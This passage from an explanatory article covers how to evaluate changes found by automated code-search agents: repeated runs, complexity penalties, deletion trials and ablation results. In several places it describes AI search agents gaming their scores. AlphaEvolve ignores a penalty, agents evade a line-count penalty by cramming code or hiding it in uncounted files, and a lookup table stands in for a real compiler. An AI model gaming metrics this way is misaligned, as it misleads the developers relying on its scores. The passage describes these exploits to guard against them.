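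Repeating the runs lowers the required gain, to 0.9 points with 16 runs of each version. To save money, a developer can test every change once and spend the extra runs on the promising ones. The final average should exclude the first score, because that score is the reason the change looked promising.

A complexity penalty puts a price on added code:

adjusted score = score − w × lines added.

Suppose a change raises the pass rate by 3 points and adds 100 lines, and the score subtracts w points per added line. With w = 0.01 the adjusted score rises by 2 points, and with w = 0.05 it falls by 2. Neither weight helps determine whether the 3-point gain is due to chance. A high weight can reject a useful error handler, and a low one accepts any addition that scores well by luck.

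Google Cloud warns that AlphaEvolve may ignore a penalty if doing so gives a higher total score. It recommends raising the penalty's weight substantially and, if that fails, stating in the task description that solutions that break the constraint are invalid whatever their score. This advice suits a strict requirement such as a memory limit. It suits complexity less well, because some complexity is worth having and a very large weight would block nearly every addition.

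The search can also exploit the penalty. An agent can put more code on each line or move it into a file that the penalty doesn't count. In the compiler example, a length penalty would have made the problem worse by favoring the lookup table, which was 5,000 lines shorter than the real compiler. Length penalties in training similarly made answers shorter but less accurate.

Karpathy's rule about equal scores avoids part of this problem. If complexity is used only to choose between versions whose scores are too close to distinguish, nobody has to decide how many points to deduct for each line, and a version with a large real gain can still win. The lookup table would have won too, so the rule still needs a held-out test.

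### Deletion trials

A deletion trial removes one component, reruns the tests and leaves the component out if the score doesn't fall by more than the noise. This can remove code that was added because of an earlier lucky score. Liu and Han ran a similar trial when they removed Claude Code's editing tools and saw no drop in performance.

Noise can also distort these trials. Suppose a component adds 1 point on average and scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If each version is run once, the version without the component scores at least as well 32% of the time. With 16 runs each, that chance falls to 3%. A developer who deletes components after single runs could therefore remove several useful ones, losing a point each time. Two components may also do the same job, so that removing either one does no harm but removing both causes failures. The final combination therefore needs its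 own test.

AIRA2's experiments show that a component's value can depend on how long the search runs. Its agents normally run code and fix errors over several steps before submitting a solution. Replacing them with single model responses lowered the average score by 5.5 points after 3 hours but by only 2.3 after 72 hours, when each average had a standard error of about 3.5. The multi-step agents are therefore easier to justify for short searches than for long ones.

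The search method can be tested the same way. When Hambardzumyan and colleagues removed the evolutionary search, so that agents started from scratch each time, the 72-hour result fell from 76.0 to 65.2. But a search that builds on earlier solutions can be simple. *FML-bench* (2026) compared six research agents on 18 machine-learning tasks, and one that kept only the best change so far nearly matched the best tree search. A seventh agent, which explored more widely only when progress stalled, beat all six.
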